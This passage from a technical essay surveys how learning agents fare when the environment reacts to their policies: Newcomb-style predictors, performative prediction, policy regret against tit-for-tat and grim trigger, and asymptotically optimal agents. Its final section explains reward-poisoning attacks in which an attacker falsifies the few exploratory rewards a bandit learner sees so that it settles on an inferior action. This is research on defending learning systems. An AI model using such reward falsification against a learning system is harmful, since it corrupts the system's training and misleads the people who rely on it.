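The loss can also be much larger than the gap between the actions. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, action 1 pays 1 − 100(p − 1/2)² when the agent takes it with probability p, and action 2 always pays 1 less. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5. This policy isn't even weakly ratifiable, because action 1 is always better. A learner that settles down must take action 1 every time, which earns −24. If it were forced to take action 2 a tenth of the time, it would earn about −15.

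### Learners that never settle

These theorems apply only if the policy converges, and it may not. In Death in Damascus, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin. An ε-greedy learner whose ε shrinks towards zero always gives one city a probability close to 1, so it can't converge to that policy or to any other. It keeps changing its favourite city. Over a long period it may spend half its days in each city, but Death can predict each day's choice with near certainty, so the average payoff is only about 20ε.

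A softmax learner can mix its actions more evenly. It takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimated value and β is the temperature. Actions with equal estimates get equal probabilities, and lowering β makes the learner greedier. This learner could in principle keep choosing each of two actions with probability 1/2, but Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that it can also fail.

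The Repellor Problem has three actions arranged in a circle. Each action earns the probability of the next one, plus a bonus if all three probabilities are above 1/4. The bonus for action i is

4 × 13³ × pᵢ × (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4).

The only strongly ratifiable policy is to take each action a third of the time, which earns about 2.03 and is also the best policy. But the factor pᵢ gives the largest bonus to the action that the learner already takes most often. At probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, for example, the actions earn about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92, so the learner shifts more probability to the first action. If any probability falls below 1/4, the bonus disappears and the policy earns at most 1/3. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner that explores forever and whose temperature falls towards zero almost surely does not converge here. A learner may therefore fail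 to reach a unique ratifiable policy even if it can randomize smoothly.

The share of rounds that a learner spends on each action may converge even if its policy does not. For problems with one situation, and learners that become almost deterministic, Bell and colleagues prove that any two actions that each keep a positive share must earn the same when the learner chooses them almost every time. Otherwise the learner would eventually notice which was better. While the learner is mostly choosing one of these actions, some other action must also look at least as good when tried, or the learner would never switch. Both cities in Damascus meet these conditions, since each earns 0 when the learner keeps choosing it, and the other city then looks better. Newcomb's problem does not allow such a split, because always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5.

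The frequency theorems don't determine which action a learner comes to favor in Newcomb's problem, but a short calculation from the example shows that it can be one-boxing. Suppose a learner averages all its past rewards from each action, explores more and more rarely, and has been one-boxing for a long time. Its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. When it explores by two-boxing it gets 15, and if this raises its estimate for two-boxing above 10, it starts two-boxing by habit. The predictor then leaves box 2 empty and two-boxing pays 5, so the estimate soon drops below 10 and the learner returns to one-boxing. Each payment of 15 offsets about one payment of 5. The learner therefore two-boxes by habit only about as often as it does by exploration, and its average reward approaches 10.

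This learner does well because its policy never converges and because it remembers the high rewards it used to get from one-boxing. But as with the troll, the outcome can depend on the learner's starting belief. A learner that starts out two-boxing records a reward of about 5 for two-boxing and almost nothing for one-boxing, so it keeps two-boxing.

If an action's share falls to zero although the learner keeps exploring it, then normally either the action looks no better than a usual habit when the learner tries it, or it would earn less as a habit itself. Two-boxing meets the second condition in the calculation above. Bell and colleagues point out an exception when the exploration is "rigged". Suppose a learner usually takes A, which earns 5, but favours C in a shrinking share of rounds. Action B would earn 10 as a habit or as a departure from A, but nothing when the learner tries it while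 favouring C. If nearly all its trials of B happen in those rare rounds, its estimate of B's reward stays near zero, however many trials it makes.

### Learners with little regret

Many learning algorithms guarantee that their average external regret goes to zero. External regret is how much less the learner earned than the best fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. In Newcomb's problem, the learner would have earned 5 more by two-boxing in each round in which it one-boxed, whatever the boxes contained, so its average regret compared with always two-boxing is 5 times the share of rounds in which it one-boxed. If the regret goes to zero, so does that share, and the learner's average income falls to 5. The restless learner that mostly one-boxes has a regret of nearly 5 a round but earns twice as much.

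Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, make the same objection using a version in which one-boxing pays 1/4 + p/2 and two-boxing pays p/4 more, where p is the probability of one-boxing. As p goes from 0 to 1, the expected reward rises from 1/4 to 3/4, but the regret, p²/4, rises too. The policy with the least regret therefore has the lowest expected reward.

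Researchers in performative prediction study a similar dependence, in which a deployed model changes the data it later learns from. For example, a bank's credit model affects what applicants report about themselves. A model or policy is performatively stable if no other would do better in the environment it creates. When there is only one situation, performative stability is the same as strong ratifiability.

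A stable model may not exist if the environment reacts abruptly. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) recall an example in which a forecaster names a number from 0 to 1 and is scored by squared error. The outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most 1/2, and 0 if it is higher. A forecaster that always switches to the best forecast for the last outcome alternates between 0 and 1, and is completely wrong every time. Forecasting 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4, the lowest possible, but it isn't stable because the outcome is then always 1, and the best forecast for that outcome is 1.

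Randomizing over models solves this. If the forecaster draws 0.5 or 0.501 with equal chance each time, the outcomes are half ones and half zeros, and its average loss is 0.2505, almost as low as that of the best fixed forecast against those outcomes. Farina and Perdomo prove a general version. If a learner's average regret vanishes, then drawing at random from the models it has used gives a mixture that becomes stable as the run gets longer, however abruptly the environment responds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) adds that a stable mixture can be turned into a single stable model in the cases that earlier work had covered, where the objective is well-conditioned and similar predictions lead to similar data.

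But stable behaviour may still be poor. In Newcomb's problem, with the boxes held fixed, always two-boxing would beat any mixture of policies by 5 times the mixture's average probability of one-boxing. The only stable mixture therefore never one-boxes. Randomizing over policies guarantees that the learner earns half.

Stability is harder to reach when actions also change later situations. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) proves that a learner can always find a mixture that is locally stable, meaning roughly that no slight change of policy would help. For some environments, however, no mixture is stable against every alternative.

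A small case of his counterexample shows why. An agent must get through two stages, choosing between the same two actions at each. One action is safe at both stages and the other is fatal. Which one is safe depends on the agent's policy, and the environment always uses the arrangement in which that policy does worse. An agent that always takes the same action therefore never survives. The best policy is to toss a fair coin at each stage, which gives a one-in-four chance of survival. But if each arrangement occurs half the time, an agent that always took action 1 in those same environments would have survived half the time. The coin-tossing policy is therefore unstable, even though an agent that switched to always taking action 1 would never survive.

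### When any randomness empties the box

Most of Bell and colleagues' results concern continuous processes. They note that a discontinuous process may have no optimal policy and no strongly ratifiable policy. For example, Newcomb's problem has no optimal policy if the predictor guesses the agent's most likely act and leaves the box empty when the probability of one-boxing is exactly 1/2. The agent's expected payoff approaches $1,000,500 as that probability falls towards 1/2, but no policy reaches that amount.

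The predictor that punishes randomization also breaks continuity. Bell and colleagues do not analyse this predictor, but the derivation below uses their definitions.

An ε-greedy learner takes both actions with positive probability as long as ε is positive, so the predictor leaves box 2 empty in every round. The learner gets $0 whenever it one-boxes and $1,000 whenever it two-boxes, whichever action it favours. If it estimates the value of each action by averaging past rewards, its first try at one-boxing replaces even a high initial estimate with $0. It soon favours two-boxing and, with ε = 0.1, averages $900 a round.

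Now suppose the designer sets ε to zero. The learner compares its records, 0 and $1,000, and two-boxes with certainty. The predictor foresees this and again leaves the box empty. The learner gets the $1,000 it expected and has no reason to try anything else, although a single round of certain one-boxing would have paid $1,000,000. Exploring had cost the learner $100 a round compared with steady two-boxing, and relying on the records from that period now loses it $999,000 a round.

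Letting ε shrink gradually doesn't help, because the box stays empty until ε is exactly zero. This learner also can't enter the profitable cycle from the earlier calculation, because one-boxing never earns it enough to make it switch back. Here too it ends up with the strongly ratifiable policy, but it gets there differently. An explorer facing a policy-sampling predictor can collect the prize while it usually one-boxes, and then switches to two-boxing for a larger reward, whereas this learner never receives the prize.

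A learner that makes no random draws can do much better. Suppose it one-boxes in round 1, two-boxes in round 2, and then repeats whichever paid more. Its policy is deterministic in each round, so the predictor fills the box in round 1 and leaves it empty in round 2. The learner receives $1,000,000 and then $1,000, so it one-boxes from then on. This is still forced exploration, and testing two-boxing costs $999,000, but only once. The scheme assumes that the predictor judges each round separately.

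A predictor that estimates the probabilities by sampling responds gradually, but its response can still be steep. Suppose it fills the box only if all of 100 samples are one-boxing. For a habitual one-boxer, it then puts in about $27 on average when ε is 0.1, and about $990,000 when ε is 0.0001. A learner that starts with the larger ε will probably have become a two-boxer long before its exploration is rare enough for the predictor to overlook. Abrupt responses also occur outside thought experiments. Farina and Perdomo cite a finding from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student is offered help if a prediction falls below a cutoff, and students' chances of graduating jump at that cutoff.

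### Learning the value of whole policies

The value-based learner goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because it credits each reward to an action, although the prediction depended on its policy. Bell and colleagues mention learners that assign values to policies instead. If such a learner spent many rounds one-boxing with each of the probabilities p = 0, 1/2 and 1, it would record average rewards of 5, 7.5 and 10 and choose to one-box every time. Raising p slightly loses 5 times the increase, because one-boxing earns 5 less than two-boxing for any given prediction. An action-value learner accounts for this loss but not for the larger gain of 10 times the increase, which comes from the predictor filling the box more often.

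In Damascus, a policy learner would learn to flip a fair coin if that was one of the policies it tried. There are infinitely many policies even with two actions, so a practical learner has to generalize from a few. Bell and colleagues consider it an open question how well this would work.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives an algorithm that deploys slightly altered versions of a policy and compares their total rewards to estimate which way to adjust it. The paper proves that the algorithm gets close to the best policy in a reasonable time. Earlier methods aimed for stable policies, which can fall short of the best one by a fixed amount. The proof requires rewards and transitions to change smoothly with the policy. It also relies on adding a bonus for randomness to the objective, and this bonus must be larger the more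 strongly the environment reacts to the policy. The algorithm therefore settles on a policy that gives every action a positive probability, so a predictor that punishes randomization would never pay it the million.

This predictor could also fool a policy learner that generalizes smoothly. One-boxing with certainty earns $1,000,000, but policies that one-box with probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would earn $100, $10 and $1. A learner extrapolating from those policies would naturally conclude that one-boxing with certainty earns nothing. It has to try the deterministic policy to learn what that policy earns.

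If the learner draws a policy at random each round, a predictor may respond to the drawn policy or to the odds of drawing each one. Mandal assumes that the environment responds to the drawn policy. Under his assumption, a learner that tosses a coin between "always one-box" and "always two-box" finds a full box half the time, even against a predictor that punishes randomizing. If that predictor responds to the odds instead, the box is always empty. The learner can avoid this problem by trying policies on a fixed schedule.

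### Testing claims without a coin

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a standard of rationality for learners that doesn't require randomness. Their learner considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The learner also estimates its own reward, and in the long run its estimates must not exceed, on average, the rewards it gets. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the learner expects, the learner must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and may reject it only if the rewards fall further and further short of the promises.

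One way to build such a learner is to hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which shrinks over time but has an infinite total, so a failed hypothesis can eventually afford another test.

Suppose one hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises $1,000,000, while a second recommends two-boxing and promises $1,001,000. If the predictor foresees the learner's choice, the first hypothesis profits while its bids are low and breaks even once it can afford to bid the full million. The second has to bid more than a million to win, gets $1,000 back and loses nearly all its money. It must then save up from a shrinking allowance, so it is tested less and less often. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if an option reliably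 yields at least a certain reward whenever the learner takes it, the learner's long-run average reward is at least that high. Their learners therefore come to one-box. The auction needs no random draws, so this should work even with a predictor that punishes randomizing, as long as the predictor can work out which hypothesis will win the auction.

Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring randomization, because a theory of choice should not depend on the agent having a coin that its environment can't predict. They still allow the learner to use one. If a merchant offers a coin toss that Death can't foresee, the toss is an option with an average payoff of 5, and they prove that the learner will earn at least that much in the long run. But the standard doesn't require the learner to invent the coin toss itself.

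They discuss a good argument for testing at random. A learner might have to choose between two strategies, one that always picks the largest number on offer and one that often picks a smaller one. If the learner happens to test the first only when all the numbers are small, the better strategy will seem worse. For any fixed testing schedule, some environment produces such a bias, much like Bell and colleagues' rigged exploration. Random tests would remove the bias if the environment could not predict them or respond to their probabilities. Promises are another remedy, because the learner compares each hypothesis with its own promise for that round, and the first strategy can promise exactly the largest number on offer.

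*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes an agent that also evaluates whole policies. It can consider several environments possible without assigning them probabilities, and it picks the policy whose average reward is highest in the worst of them. Its designers give it a model of the type of environment it is in and report that it chooses the best policy in Newcomb's problem.

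A worst-case rule favours randomizing in rock-paper-scissors, but it can also favour a deterministic policy. Suppose the agent faces Newcomb's boxes, with the usual amounts, and can't tell which of the four types of predictor filled them. One-boxing with certainty earns $1,000,000 with all four. Any other policy could meet the predictor that punishes randomizing, or the one that foresees two-boxing, so it guarantees at most $1,000. The agent should therefore one-box with certainty, and it can work this out without experimenting if its list of possible predictors is right.

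## Proofs about repeated play: when deterministic learners lose and when one random move is fatal

Committing to one box works because every predictor on that list rewards an agent that is certain to one-box. Certainty is a disadvantage in matching pennies, where each player shows heads or tails and the opponent wins the round if the coins match. An opponent that knows a deterministic learner's program can compute its next move and match it every time.

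Such a learner also has large external regret. If it loses all T rounds, the opponent must have shown one side in at least half of them, so always showing the other side would have won at least T/2 rounds. Making the program more complicated doesn't help, and neither does a pseudorandom number generator if the opponent knows its seed. The opponent can work out the whole match and write down its moves beforehand, without watching the game.

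### Hiding the next move

A learner that randomizes can do much better if the opponent can't predict its random choices. It starts by giving heads and tails a weight of 1 each. After each round, whichever side it picked, it multiplies the losing side's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number. In the next round, it picks each side with probability proportional to that side's weight.

To see why this works, let p be the probability that the learner gave to the losing side in some round. The total weight then shrinks by a factor of at most exp(−ηp + η²/8), by a standard inequality. Let L be the sum of these probabilities, which is the number of rounds the learner expects to lose. After T rounds, the total weight is at most 2·exp(−ηL + η²T/8). If the better of the two sides would have lost B rounds, its own weight is exp(−ηB), and the total can't be smaller than that. Taking logarithms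 gives

L − B ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η makes the right-hand side about 0.59√T. Over 10,000 rounds, the randomized learner therefore loses on average at most about 59 more rounds than the better fixed side. That side loses at most 5,000, so the randomized learner loses at most about 5,059 on average, while the deterministic learner loses all 10,000.

In the proof, the opponent knows the learner's program, every past move and the current probabilities, but it must choose its move before the learner's random draw. If it can also predict the draw, it wins all T rounds, and every learner has an external regret of at least T/2.

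The learner randomizes only to hide its next move. It doesn't need to explore, because after each round it knows what the other side would have earned. A small amount of random exploration does not hide the move well enough. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 shows its favourite side 95% of the time, so an opponent that knows the favourite wins 95% of the rounds. Tossing a fair coin every round limits the loss to half the rounds on average, but it also wins only half against a weak opponent. If the opponent shows heads 60% of the time, the weighted learner soon wins close to 60% of rounds.

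In many games, the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took. The EXP3 algorithm handles this case by dividing each observed loss by the probability of the action taken, which makes its loss estimates correct on average. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an upper bound of √(7Tk ln k) on its external regret over T rounds, with k actions and losses between 0 and 1. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 312.

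### Regret when the opponent reacts

These bounds hold the opponent's past moves fixed, which makes little sense if the opponent would have moved differently. Take a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs for the learner:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

The opponent plays tit-for-tat: it cooperates in round 1 and then copies the learner's previous move. Always cooperating earns 3 a round, while always defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. But external regret is calculated as if the opponent's moves would stay the same whatever the learner did, so a learner that always cooperates has a regret of 2 a round for not defecting. As in Newcomb's problem, a learner whose average regret goes to zero must almost entirely stop making the choice that earns more in the long run. Here that choice is cooperating,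 and the learner's average payoff falls to 1 a round.

Arora and colleagues call the comparison behind external regret peculiar, because in it the adversary reacts to the learner's actual moves while the learner secretly makes others. They also show how a learner could exploit the definition. If some action makes the adversary impose the maximum loss on every action in the next round, a learner that keeps taking it has almost no regret, because the alternatives are assigned the same loss.

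They propose policy regret instead. Let f(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the moves x₁ to x_t. If the learner's moves were X₁, X₂ and so on, its two regrets against always taking action y are the expected values of

external: Σ f(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)

policy: Σ f(X₁, …, X_t) − Σ f(y, …, y).

In each case the learner's regret is the largest value for any y. If the adversary ignores the past, the two formulas agree.

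*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no external regret. The tit-for-tat example shows that such a learner can still have external regret. Always cooperating earns more than always defecting once the opponent's reactions are counted, so it has no policy regret, but its external regret is 2 per round.

### Adversaries with long and short memories

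Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can keep its policy regret low against every adversary. In their construction, the learner takes some action y in round 1 with positive probability p, and the adversary imposes no loss in that round. If the learner's first move was y, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does; otherwise it never loses anything. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while always taking any action other than y would have incurred no loss. Its external regret is zero because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

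With two actions, y can be the learner's likelier first move, so the learner expects to lose at least (T − 1)/2. A deterministic learner loses T − 1. Randomizing can halve the expected loss here, but no strategy can eliminate it, because the learner has no evidence about which action to avoid before its first move.

In another example from the same paper, the adversary repeats EXP3's calculations and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives that action. EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly among the k actions and loses about 1/k a round. A player who always took the same action would lose almost nothing in the long run, because the adversary's copy of the calculations would keep lowering that action's probability and therefore its loss.

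The prospects are better if the adversary remembers only the learner's last m moves. The learner can then play in batches. It draws an action, repeats it for τ rounds, and treats the average loss over the batch as the result of a single trial. Only the first m rounds of a batch still depend on the previous action. If the original algorithm's external regret over J trials is at most R(J), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

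τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches make the second term smaller but leave fewer trials. For EXP3, the best batch length τ is proportional to T^(1/3), and the policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). With two actions, a million rounds and an adversary that remembers one move, each batch lasts about 47 rounds. The bound on policy regret is then about 43,000, or 4% of the largest possible loss, compared with about 3,100 for external regret.

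Against tit-for-tat, a batch of 47 cooperations earns an average of at least 2.94 per round, even if it follows a batch of defections. A batch of defections earns at most 1.09 per round on average. The learner now sees what each action earns when repeated, so it learns to cooperate.

With the same batches, the learner loses at least 46 rounds in every 47 when it plays matching pennies against an opponent that shows whatever the learner showed in the previous round. Yet it has no policy regret, because always showing heads or always showing tails would have done even worse. Tossing a fair coin would have won half the rounds, and alternating between heads and tails would have won nearly all of them. Low policy regret therefore doesn't guarantee good play, because the constant actions it is measured against can do very badly.

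### One defection against grim trigger

Grim trigger, a familiar strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, punishes a single move forever, so an adversary that does this is less contrived than it may seem. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the other side defects once, and then defects in every later round. It doesn't need to predict anything or know the learner's probabilities, since it reacts only to moves it has seen.

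Suppose a learner normally cooperates but has a 1% chance of defecting in each round to explore. On average it cooperates for 99 rounds before its first defection. The chance that cooperation lasts 100 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that it lasts 500 is below 1%. The defection that ends cooperation earns 5, which makes defecting look better than cooperating. After that, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns nothing, so the results of later exploration also favor defecting. The learner now earns 2 less per round than it did while cooperation lasted.

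The table shows the result over 10,000 rounds for several exploration rates, if the learner simply defects once cooperation has broken down.

| Chance of defecting each round | Chance of at least one such defection | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | nearly 100% | 10,202 |
| 0.1% | nearly 100% | 12,002 |
| 0.01% | 63% | 22,644 |
| 0.0001% | 1% | 29,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 30,000 |

A lower exploration rate helps only if it makes the learner unlikely to explore at all. If the rate is low enough to keep the average loss down to 100, the learner has a 99% chance of finishing the game without ever defecting, so it usually learns nothing about defecting.

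Letting the rate fall over time leads to the same dilemma. If the rates add up to infinity, as they do when the rate is 1/t, the learner is certain to defect eventually. If it defects with probability 1/t² from round 2 onwards, it has an even chance of never defecting, and so of never finding out what would have happened if it had.

The batched version of EXP3 does not protect the learner, because the grim-trigger player's behaviour depends on everything the learner has done. Yet the player needs to remember only the last round. It defects if either side defected in that round, so once it defects, it keeps defecting. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, point out that players can store information in their own moves like this, and prove that it can make low regret impossible even when strategies depend on only one past round.

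### Testing an opponent without ruining the game

*Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008) compares grim trigger, against which the best policy is never to defect, with an opponent that always cooperates, against which the best policy is always to defect. The two opponents behave identically until the learner defects, and that first defection permanently ends cooperation with grim trigger. No learner, random or deterministic, can therefore play optimally against both unless it can restart the game.

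Whether to run the test depends on what the learner believes. Say it gives probability q to grim trigger and 1 − q to an opponent that always cooperates. If it defects in round 1, its expected total over T rounds is

5T(1 − q) + (T + 4)q,

compared with 3T if it never defects. In a long game it should therefore defect only if it thinks grim trigger is less likely than not. A 1% explorer ignores this calculation and runs the test sooner or later, even if it is almost sure that the result will be ruinous.

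The cost of a test also depends on how long the opponent holds a grudge. Suppose the learner defects once and then plays as well as it can:

| Opponent | Effect of one test, compared with always cooperating |
|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Gains 2 in that round, and 2 in each later one if the learner goes on defecting |
| Tit-for-tat | Loses 1 in total |
| Defects for 20 rounds, then forgives | Loses 38 in total |
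| Grim trigger | Loses about 2 a round for the rest of the game |

Against the opponent that forgives after 20 rounds, a learner that defects 1% of the time while the two are cooperating averages about 2.68 a round, which is 0.32 less than it would get by always cooperating. Against grim trigger, it would lose nearly 2 a round.

*How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1998) builds this kind of foresight into a learner. The learner keeps several models of the opponent, each with a probability, and judges every action by its long-run effect on both its earnings and its knowledge of the opponent. The paper gives an efficient algorithm for finding a nearly optimal way to explore against a given mixture of models. In experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it did better than other methods of exploring. Carmel and Markovitch's earlier *Exploration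 and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997) had found that exploration could significantly improve the results of a learner that models its opponent. The protection depends on which models the learner considers, though, so a learner that has never considered grim trigger won't foresee the danger of a single defection.

Chakraborty and Stone's own learner is instead optimistic about what it hasn't seen. It treats the last few moves by both players as its situation, records how the opponent responds in each situation, and assumes that in any new one the opponent will respond in the way that is best for the learner. It then plays the best plan under this model. Its optimism leads it to try unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't need to randomize to explore. Chakraborty and Stone prove that it converges to the best response if it can always get from any situation to any other.

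Grim trigger violates that condition. The optimistic learner expects its defection to go unpunished, so it defects at the start and immediately loses the opponent's cooperation. Exploring without randomness doesn't help, because the defection does the harm however the learner chose it.

A fresh start would limit the learner's loss. If it meets a series of similar opponents for 100 rounds each, it loses about 200 by ruining the first game, but it can use what it learned in all the others. Chakraborty and Stone mention online auctions, where an auctioneer repeatedly sells goods to a pool of bidders. Bids are final, but the process starts again with each new item. Their later *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning* presents an algorithm that is also designed to secure the payoff a player can guarantee itself against any opponent. Against grim trigger, that payoff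 is the 1 a round from mutual defection.

In 2006, Daniela de Farias and Nimrod Megiddo published another family of algorithms for opponents that react. Arora and colleagues say the analysis assumes that the learner can, at any point in the game, estimate the true value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough. This assumption holds against tit-for-tat, where cooperating earns 3 again after one bad round, but not against grim trigger, where a learner that has defected once can cooperate for a million rounds and still get nothing.

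### Environments that forgive

*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, turns the idea of forgiveness into a precise condition. Suppose person A takes k actions, perhaps all of them bad, and then discovers what the environment is like and acts as well as possible. Person B has acted optimally from the beginning. The environment is value-stable if A can keep up with B from then on, apart from a loss that grows more slowly than k. (The full definition also allows for chance and for a small shortfall per round.)

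Tit-for-tat is value-stable because A loses at most 3 by returning to cooperation, whatever A did before. Grim trigger is not, because once A has defected, A falls 2 further behind in every round. A third kind of opponent shows why the loss has to grow more slowly than k. This opponent cooperates only while the learner has cooperated at least as often as it has defected. The learner can always restore cooperation eventually, so it can still reach the best long-run average. But k defections take k cooperations to make up for, and a learner that keeps running longer and longer tests loses reward making up for each one.

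Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable collection of value-stable environments, a single policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every one of them. The policy tries to earn the reward that its favoured hypothesis predicts. From time to time it switches to a rival hypothesis that predicts a higher reward and tries to earn that amount. If it fails, it rejects the rival. If both predictions hold, it tests them with increasing accuracy until it can rule one hypothesis out. The policy can be deterministic throughout, so where mistakes are reversible, a learner can explore forever without randomizing or lowering its long-run average reward.

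Recent work has looked for weaker or more practical forms of forgetting. Liu and colleagues define a regret that compares the learner with strategies that respond to past moves, and not just with constant actions. Two players who both use tit-for-tat have low regret by this standard. To make low regret achievable, the opponents must forget. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action may differ between them by a factor of at most

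1/(1 − γ^(L+1)),

where γ is a number below 1. Grim trigger violates this, since an old defection changes the probability of cooperating from 1 to 0. So does strict tit-for-tat, because the condition also applies when L is 0. An opponent that copies the learner's last move 90% of the time would satisfy it.

The condition can be very demanding. One of their efficient algorithms requires γ to be at most 1/8 with two players. An opponent that cooperates half the time after one history could then cooperate at most 56% of the time after any other, so it could barely punish or reward the learner's earlier moves. Another of their algorithms permits stronger reactions, but the opponent must change its strategy slowly and give every action some minimum probability, which in effect means making occasional random moves. This would help with a grim-trigger player that looks only at the last round, since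 a random cooperative move could end the punishment if the learner happened to cooperate in the same round.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, considers opponents that respond to the learner's last m policies, not only its moves, and so closely resemble a predictor that knows the learner's probabilities. The learner keeps each policy for a stretch of play whose maximum length doubles each time, but drops it early if the results contradict the model behind it. Its policy regret grows like √T. This is slower than T^(2/3), but the opponent must follow one fixed rule, while the adversary in the 2012 theorem can change its behaviour over time.

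Arora also requires the opponent's response to change smoothly with the policy, so a little exploration changes the response only a little. This requirement excludes the predictor that punishes any randomness, as does Bell and colleagues' continuity condition.

### Why deterministic agents fall short in the limit

Value-stability lets a deterministic policy achieve the best long-run average, but strong asymptotic optimality is a stricter standard. An agent meets it for a class of environments if, in every one of them, the agent's value approaches the best possible value with probability 1. An agent's value at any moment is the reward it can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showed in 2011 that no deterministic agent meets this standard for the class of all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate.

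A small example shows why. Action A always pays 1/2. In world 1, action B always pays 0. Let each reward count for 90% as much as the one before, and scale values so that a steady reward of 1/2 has a value of 1/2. Now follow a deterministic agent in world 1:

- If it tries B infinitely often, then each time it is about to do so, its value is at least 0.05 below the best possible. Its value never settles at the optimum.
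- If it tries B for the last time in some round n, imagine a world 2 that is identical up to round n but where B pays 1 from then on. The agent sees the same things in both worlds, so in world 2 it takes A forever and gets half of what it could.

An agent that tries B with probability 1/t in round t avoids both problems. In world 1, its expected loss from trying B in round t shrinks to zero as t grows. In world 2, it is certain to try B again eventually and discover that B now yields 1.

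Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, prove that a random agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, as long as it doesn't become ever more farsighted. Some discoveries take several steps, so their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, its probability of following an m-step expedition rises with how much it expects to learn, up to 1/(m²(m + 1)). Inq decides at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would make its value collapse each time it set out. As a result, it rarely completes a long one. For a three-step expedition the maximum is 1/36 per step, so the random draws lead Inq through all three steps at most once in about 47,000 attempts. Its exploration dies out because its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn.

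This advantage of randomness is limited. The deterministic agent could try B in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its value would dip around each of those rounds, but the dips would become so rare that its average shortfall would go to zero. Strong optimality matters only if the dips themselves must disappear. The theorem also covers only environments that respond to the agent's past actions, so it doesn't apply to a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities and punishes randomness.

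Strong optimality doesn't protect the agent from grim trigger either. Cohen and colleagues compare the agent's value with the best value still available given what has already happened. Once the agent has defected, it can earn at most 1 a round, and it counts as optimal if it does. Ryabko and Hutter would still compare it with an agent that had cooperated all along and earned 3 a round.

*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports that an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually be incapacitated, a result from joint work with Cohen and Hutter. The agent has to keep testing actions that might be traps, like Demski's button that destroys the world. Catt also describes Mentee, an agent that gives up asymptotic optimality and explores by following a human mentor. It asks for help less often over time and learns to do better than the mentor. If the mentor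 never defects, Mentee's exploration would not provoke a grim-trigger player, but Mentee could still provoke one by defecting in the mistaken belief that it was safe.

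## Proofs about attacks aimed at the rounds in which a learner explores

A grim-trigger player makes the learner's later rewards worse. An attacker can do similar harm just by falsifying the rewards that the learner sees, without changing the actual rewards.

An attacker needs to falsify the fewest results when it targets the rounds in which a learner explores. A good learner explores less and less, so these rounds are few, but they supply nearly all of its evidence about the actions it doesn't favour. There are therefore few true results to outweigh a false one.

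### How few rewards an attacker has to falsify

Suppose a learner has two actions. Action G always pays 1 and action B always pays 0.5. The learner explores in each of the first ten rounds and with probability 10/t in round t after that, picking either action with equal chance. Over 100,000 rounds, it expects to explore in

10 + 10 × (1/11 + 1/12 + … + 1/100,000) ≈ 10 + 91.6 ≈ 102

rounds, and about 51 of these try G. An attacker lowers the reward to 0.4 each time the learner takes G. G then looks worse than B, so the learner takes it only when exploring, and loses about 50,000 in total. Without the attacker it would have lost about 25. The attacker altered one reward in 2,000, by a total of about 31. Even if it had falsified the result of every exploratory round, it would have altered only about 0.1% of the rewards.

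This attacker knows how much reward each action gives, but *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that it doesn't need to. The paper's attacker sees which action the learner took and the resulting reward, and can subtract any amount before the learner sees that reward. It wants the learner to take some inferior action, the target, nearly all the time. Whenever an ε-greedy learner takes another action, the attacker subtracts just enough to bring that action's average reward below the target's, with a margin for chance errors in the averages. The target then looks best whenever the learner isn't exploring. Unlike the troll, this attacker doesn't need to know why the learner acted, because the learner now takes the other actions only to explore.

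If the exploration rate is proportional to 1/t, the total amount the attacker subtracts over T rounds grows roughly like

D log T + σK√(log T),

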